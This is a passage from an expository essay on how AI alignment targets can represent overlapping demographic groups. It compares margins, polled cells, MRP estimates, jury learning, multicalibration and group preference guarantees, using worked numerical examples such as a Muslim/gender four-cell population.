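| Muslim men | 50% | 10% |
| Non-Muslim women | 50% | 10% |
| Non-Muslim men | 50% | 90% |
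| All women, and all men | 50% | 50% |
| All Muslims, and all non-Muslims | 50% | 50% |

The two populations have identical margins, so a survey that reports only margins cannot distinguish them. The margins also stay the same for any t between −50 and 50 if approval is (50 + t)% among Muslim women and non-Muslim men, and (50 − t)% among Muslim men and non-Muslim women. Approval among Muslim women could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. The problem gets worse with more attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes form 1,024 cells, but the population total and the margins supply only 11 independent figures.

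Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe the same problem in automated decisions. They imagine a classifier that gives a positive result to every Black man and every White woman, and to nobody else. If race and gender are unrelated and evenly split, half of each group (men, women, Black people and White people) receives a positive result, but no Black woman does. They call this fairness gerrymandering, and they found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later evidence that common methods for making classifiers fair often meet the fairness requirement for each attribute but violate it for combinations of attributes.

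### How additivity changes a decision

Additivity fills the gap by assuming that the effects of the identities add up. In the four-cell example, it predicts 50% approval in every cell, which is correct for Population 1 but off by 40 percentage points in every cell of Population 2.

The margins are somewhat more informative in the earlier example, where 50% of the population, 60% of group A and 70% of group B approve. If each group is half the population and the two memberships are unrelated, approval among people in both groups must lie between 60% and 100%. Assuming additivity as well puts it at 80%.

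Suppose a rule allows a behaviour only if at least 75% of people who belong to both groups approve of it, and their actual approval meets that threshold. If a developer asks a persona instead and one identity dominates its answers, the simulated approval is 60% or 70%, and the rule forbids the behaviour.

Dominance can also cause a rule to permit a behaviour it should block. Suppose that 50% of the whole population, 40% of group A and 30% of group B approve of a behaviour, so additivity predicts 20% approval among people in both groups. A rule that blocks anything with less than 25% approval should block this behaviour, but would permit it if a dominated persona reported 30% or 40%. If 70% of A and 30% of B approve instead, the two shifts cancel out and additivity predicts 50%, while a dominated persona reports strong support or strong opposition.

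These reversals matter because an error in a small cell barely changes the population total but can change the result of a rule that applies to each group separately. Additivity doesn't remove this risk, since an additive formula could predict 80% for a cell whose real figure is 74%. Current models also misjudge groups defined by a single attribute so badly that a simulated figure of 70% or 80% would be weak evidence even if the model combined identities perfectly.

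### When personas stand in for people

Suppose a developer assembles a panel of simulated people and reserves ten places for Black Republicans. If these personas answer as any Republican would, the panel gains ten Republicans but none of the views specific to Black Republicans. Models most often underweight minority races and religions relative to their real influence on people's answers, so a panel designed to include these minorities could leave out the views it was meant to add.

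Simulating more people doesn't correct a persona that keeps one identity and loses another. If 80% of the real people in a cell approve but the persona approves only 60% of the time, a hundred simulated answers give an estimate near 60%, with a standard error of about 5 points. Ten thousand answers reduce the standard error to 0.5 points, which makes the estimate look more trustworthy, but it is still 20 points too low. Giving the cell extra weight can make the target worse, because the weight goes to the identity the persona kept. For example, if simulated Black Republicans answer like other Republicans, doubling their votes gives Republican views more influence.

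Simulated groups may not add up to a coherent population. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) asked models to answer as a man, as a woman and as an average person, rating how harmful various claims could be to specific groups. If men rate a claim 2 on average and women rate it 4, the overall average has to lie between 2 and 4. Only 12 of the 96 combinations of six models, four divisive topics and four prompt wordings passed a test that required this for at least 80% of claims.

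In a stricter test, one fixed mix of men and women had to explain the average ratings across a whole topic, and only 19 of the 96 combinations passed. Part of the failure may be noise, because some models gave men and women almost the same ratings even on abortion, leaving only a narrow range that a mix could cover. The study tested only gender. Still, a developer who builds a target from simulated men and women could get a different result from one who asks the same model about people in general.

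### Margins, large cells or estimated cells

A target that uses only margins is the easiest to measure, because every survey has many women and usually enough members of each large religion. It also has few enough groups for the public to understand and debate the rule. But opposite views can cancel out, as in Population 2, and nobody looking at the target would notice.

A developer can instead poll every cell above a minimum size, such as 100 respondents. This requires no assumption about how identities combine, and it can reveal interactions. But it leaves out the smallest groups. Their position is much like that of the plaintiff in *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, whose employer had too few Black women to show a pattern.

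With a low minimum number of respondents per cell, a rule that gives every small cell a veto blocks almost everything, mostly because of sampling noise. Suppose that true approval is 80% in each of 20 cells and the rule requires at least 75% in all of them. With 30 respondents per cell, each cell's poll has about a 24% chance of showing less than 75%, so all 20 cells will pass less than 1% of the time. With 100 respondents per cell, they will all pass only about 16% of the time.

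MRP, the survey method that pools data across cells, can estimate even the smallest ones. If real cells typically depart from the additive prediction by 3 points, a cell predicted at 80% has only about a 5% chance of having a true value below 75%. That makes the prediction more reliable than a poll of 30 people. Rennard and Xypolopoulos see the near-additivity of real groups as support for the assumption behind this method.

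MRP pulls estimates for small groups towards what their margins predict, so it can miss unusual views. It also raises a question of legitimacy, because a target could be described as including Muslim women when few or none of them were asked. Even an accurate estimate of their views would not mean that they had taken part.

Some alignment methods pool information in a similar way. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) uses traits that groups share to improve these predictions for groups with little data. In almost all its experiments, it outperformed an earlier method also designed for fairness between groups. As with MRP, the benefit depends on small groups resembling larger ones.

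### Juries of individuals

Jury learning models people individually instead of assuming that everyone in a group shares one view. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how individual people would rate the toxicity of a new comment. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280.

The person running the classifier then describes who should sit in each of twelve jury seats. A description can name one attribute or several, as in "a Black LGBTQ+ woman". The system randomly picks real annotators who match, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and takes the median of their averages.

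| Information used to predict a person's rating | Average error on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| The comment only | 0.90 |
| The comment and the person's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the person's groups and their other ratings | 0.61 |

The full model's error also differed less between groups. It was 0.65 for Black annotators and 0.62 for Asian annotators, compared with 1.12 and 0.83 for the standard classifier.

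Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse the choices of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the original data implied. The juries changed 13.6% of the classifier's decisions, mainly on comments that the annotators disagreed about.

The approach suits crossing groups because a real annotator has all their attributes at once, so a Black woman's ratings reflect the combined effect of her identities, whether or not it is additive. But whoever composes the jury still has to specify the right combinations of attributes. About 16% of the annotators in the test data were Black. If the share is the same among women, six seats filled with randomly chosen women would include no Black woman 36% of the time.

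Small cells remain difficult. On average, Gordon and colleagues dropped 4% of the seat descriptions because moderators wanted more people with a combination of identities than the data contained. They also warn that the model could erase unusual intersectional views because it learns about each annotator partly from similar people. They report results for only two cells, including conservative Hispanic men, so the extent of this problem is unclear. Repeating the jury many times protects against errors about a few members but not against an error that affects most of them.

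Jury learning requires someone to choose explicitly who sits on the jury. A moderator could leave out the people a comment targets or choose jurors who share the moderator's prejudices. Gordon and colleagues recommend publishing the jury's composition so that others can challenge it.

Other methods avoid naming groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) represents people's preferences with several reward functions rather than one average. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size without knowing who belongs to which group. Both are useful when identity data are missing or too sensitive to collect. But matching the population's overall split cannot show who holds which view. Populations 1 and 2 both divide 50 to 50, so a target that reproduces this split fits both, even though Muslim women approve at a much higher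 rate in one than in the other.

### Guarantees for many overlapping groups

Kearns and colleagues propose checking a large collection of groups, including combinations of attributes. For every group in the collection, they require

(group's share of the population) × (gap between the group's rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

The rate could be how often people in the group receive a positive decision, and γ is the largest violation allowed. In the paper's example, Black women are 25% of the population and their rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate. Multiplying that share by that gap gives a violation of 0.125 for Black women, while the violation is zero for women as a whole and for Black people as a whole.

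Because the rule multiplies the gap by the group's size, it protects small groups less. If γ is 0.01, a group that makes up 20% of the population can be at most 5 points from the overall rate, but a group of 2% can be up to 50 points away. A group of 1% or less has no protection. Kearns and colleagues defend this because nobody can measure a tiny group's rate reliably, but it means the guarantee is weakest for the people an intersectional target is supposed to include.

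Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues show that the search is equivalent to a prediction problem. If an auditor can predict a classifier's decisions from people's protected attributes better than a constant guess, some group is being treated differently. This problem is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning methods often solve it in practice. They use this result to train a classifier in a contest between a learner, which tries to make accurate decisions, and an auditor, which looks for the group with the largest violation. They tested a version of the method on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes.

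This guarantee concerns equal treatment, such as whether an assistant refuses some groups' requests more often than others'. It would be the wrong requirement for opinions, because a target should not require Muslim women and non-Muslim men to approve of something at the same rate.

Multicalibration suits opinions better. It requires predictions to be accurate within every sufficiently large group in a chosen collection, even when the groups overlap (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*). Suppose a model predicts how likely each person is to approve of a response. Among the Muslim women to whom it assigns an 80% chance, about 80% should approve, and the same should hold for every other predicted value and group in the collection.

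The four-cell example shows why it matters which groups are in the collection. In Population 2, a model that predicts 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated for women, men, Muslims and non-Muslims. If the collection also includes Muslim women, the model fails because its prediction for them is 40 points too low. The learning method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would find this group, raise its predictions towards 90%, and continue until no group in the collection has a large error. They prove that this barely reduces overall accuracy.

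Adding groups to the collection requires little extra data, but including smaller groups requires much more. By the study's upper bound, halving the minimum group size multiplies the number of people needed by about 2.8, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by about 45. The data must come from real people, because calibrating a model to simulated answers would reproduce the simulation's mistakes.

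### Overlapping groups in alignment research

Much recent work on pluralistic alignment avoids the problem of overlap by assuming that each person belongs to only one group. For example, *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies whose feedback a developer should collect when it can collect only a limited amount. It sets a minimum standard for each subgroup, but its analysis assumes that the subgroups divide the population without overlapping. Women and Muslims therefore could not both be subgroups, although the four cells formed by crossing gender with being Muslim could.

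*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses overlapping groups. A Muslim woman belongs to two groups but receives only one response, so separately trained models for women and for Muslims could conflict. Training a separate model for each combination of memberships would avoid the conflict, but ten groups could produce 1,024 combinations, each with little data.

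GLHF learns a single policy that can respond differently to users who belong to different groups. Each person in the training data compares only one pair of responses. GLHF keeps a mix of responses for every group, combines the mixes for the groups a person belongs to, and updates them after that person chooses. It guarantees that no named group would, on average, much prefer any fixed mix of responses to what the policy gives its members.

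The permitted error depends mainly on how many people from a group are in the data, and much less on the number of groups. A group a quarter the size of another is allowed about twice the error. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues compared each group's average satisfaction with what its best fixed mix could have achieved. For the worst-off group, the best mix was 1.08 times as good as what GLHF provided and 1.28 times as good as what a standard method that ignores groups provided.

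The guarantee covers only the groups that the developer names. Suppose the people in Population 2 choose between responses X and Y, and the approval figures give the share of each group that prefers X. A policy that always gives Y satisfies the guarantee for women, men, Muslims and non-Muslims, because each group is evenly split. Yet 90% of Muslim women prefer X. Naming Muslim women as a group would rule this policy out.

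Choices between two responses show which one a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. When people almost always choose the response they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly, their choices contain little information about how strong their preferences are. This weakens the guarantee on satisfaction, and Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method using one comparison per person can do better in the worst case. The guarantee is much stronger if the members of a group share a favourite response.

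### Why accuracy does not settle whose values count

Suppose a multicalibrated model correctly predicts that 80% of Muslim women and 30% of Muslim men approve of a response. These predictions don't determine whether the assistant should give it, because a majority vote, a veto for every group and extra weight for the people most affected could each lead to a different decision. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the task as handling "partially overlapping and sometimes conflicting sets of values". Better measurement makes such conflicts visible, and people then have to decide how to resolve them.

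The choice of groups is a value judgement. A guarantee for groups defined by religion and gender gives disabled people no specific protection unless they are also one of the chosen groups.

Accurate predictions can also preserve an injustice in the data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that multicalibration does not address unfair data, and they accept that a history of discrimination can justify preferential treatment. Similarly, a group's reported preferences might reflect what its members have learned to expect from institutions. A calibrated model would reproduce those preferences whether or not a developer should act on them.

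| Basis of the target | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Margins only | Well measured and easy to explain | Opposite views in different cells can cancel out |
| Cells above a minimum size | Can reveal interactions without a model | Leaves out the smallest groups, and noise can decide the result |
| MRP estimates | Cover every cell and use all the data | Make small groups look like what their margins predict |
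| Jury of individuals | Keeps all of a person's attributes together | Gives power to whoever chooses the jury |
| Guarantees for overlapping groups | Can cover many groups at once | Protect only named groups of sufficient size, and don't say how to weigh them |

A developer could combine these approaches by estimating all the cells with MRP, then polling real people where the estimate is close to the threshold or there is reason to expect an interaction. At 80% approval, about 250 respondents would give a standard error of 2.5 points. The developer could then use a multicalibration check to look for groups whose estimates are inaccurate, and a jury or another public process could decide how to weigh the groups' views.

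### Whether near-additivity makes cells unnecessary

If real cells are close to additive, there is a strong case for estimating typical opinions from better data on margins and ignoring the cells. In the Pew data, the additive formula predicted opinions for pairs of identities about as accurately as sampling noise allowed, so polling every cell on every question would waste money.

But knowing how to calculate a cell's view is different from giving that view any influence. Take the example in which 60% of group A and 70% of group B approve. With groups that are each half the population and unrelated, exact additivity gives these figures:

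| Cell | Approval |
|---|---|
| In both groups | 80% |
| In B only | 60% |
| In A only | 40% |
| In neither | 20% |

In this example, a rule that requires majority approval in groups A and B is satisfied. If the rule also requires a majority in each cell, it is not satisfied, because most people who are only in A disapprove. The choice between margins and cells changes the decision even though the example contains no interaction between A and B.

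There may also be exceptions to the average result. Vote choice and some judgements of chatbot safety showed signs of interactions, and the Pew questions were not about how AI systems should behave. For a new question, a developer should therefore treat additivity as a first estimate and test it on at least some cells.

*CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well models represent communities, found that a profile combining all of a person's group identities predicted individual answers best. It concludes that this supports intersectional modelling. The result is a reason to use more than one attribute, but it leaves open whether the attributes interact, because several identities with purely additive effects would also predict better together than one alone.

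### Whether finer cells create finer stereotypes

Replacing "women" with "Muslim women" can produce a narrower stereotype. If 80% of Muslim women approve of a response, an assistant that gives it to all of them misjudges one in five because of their identity. Most of the variation in people's views usually lies within such groups, so dividing the groups further won't remove the problem.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a similar fault in lending. A bank could assign every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated for the group as a whole but would harm its creditworthy members. Multicalibration helps only if the data and the chosen collection of groups make it possible to identify those members.

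Population 2 shows both sides of this objection. A single default response suits half the population, while a separate default for each cell suits 90%. But the remaining 10% get a response they dislike because the system assumed that they agree with others who share their religion and gender.

Developers can use the cells to check whether a common default works badly for Muslim women without the assistant ever guessing that a particular user is one. GLHF, however, needs to know each user's memberships to choose a response, which reduces privacy and increases the risk of stereotyping. In that case, a user's stated wishes should override the group default. The jury-learning results support this, since a person's past ratings improved predictions more than twice as much as their group memberships did.

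The objection is strongest against simulated cells. Telling a model to emphasise race or religion more might stop it from ignoring them, but could also produce a caricature. Rennard and Xypolopoulos recommend matching the size of differences measured among real people instead of making groups as distinct as possible. A developer can test whether a finer cell is worth using by checking whether its figure predicts the answers of held-out real members better than the margins do. If it doesn't, the extra label adds only a stereotype.
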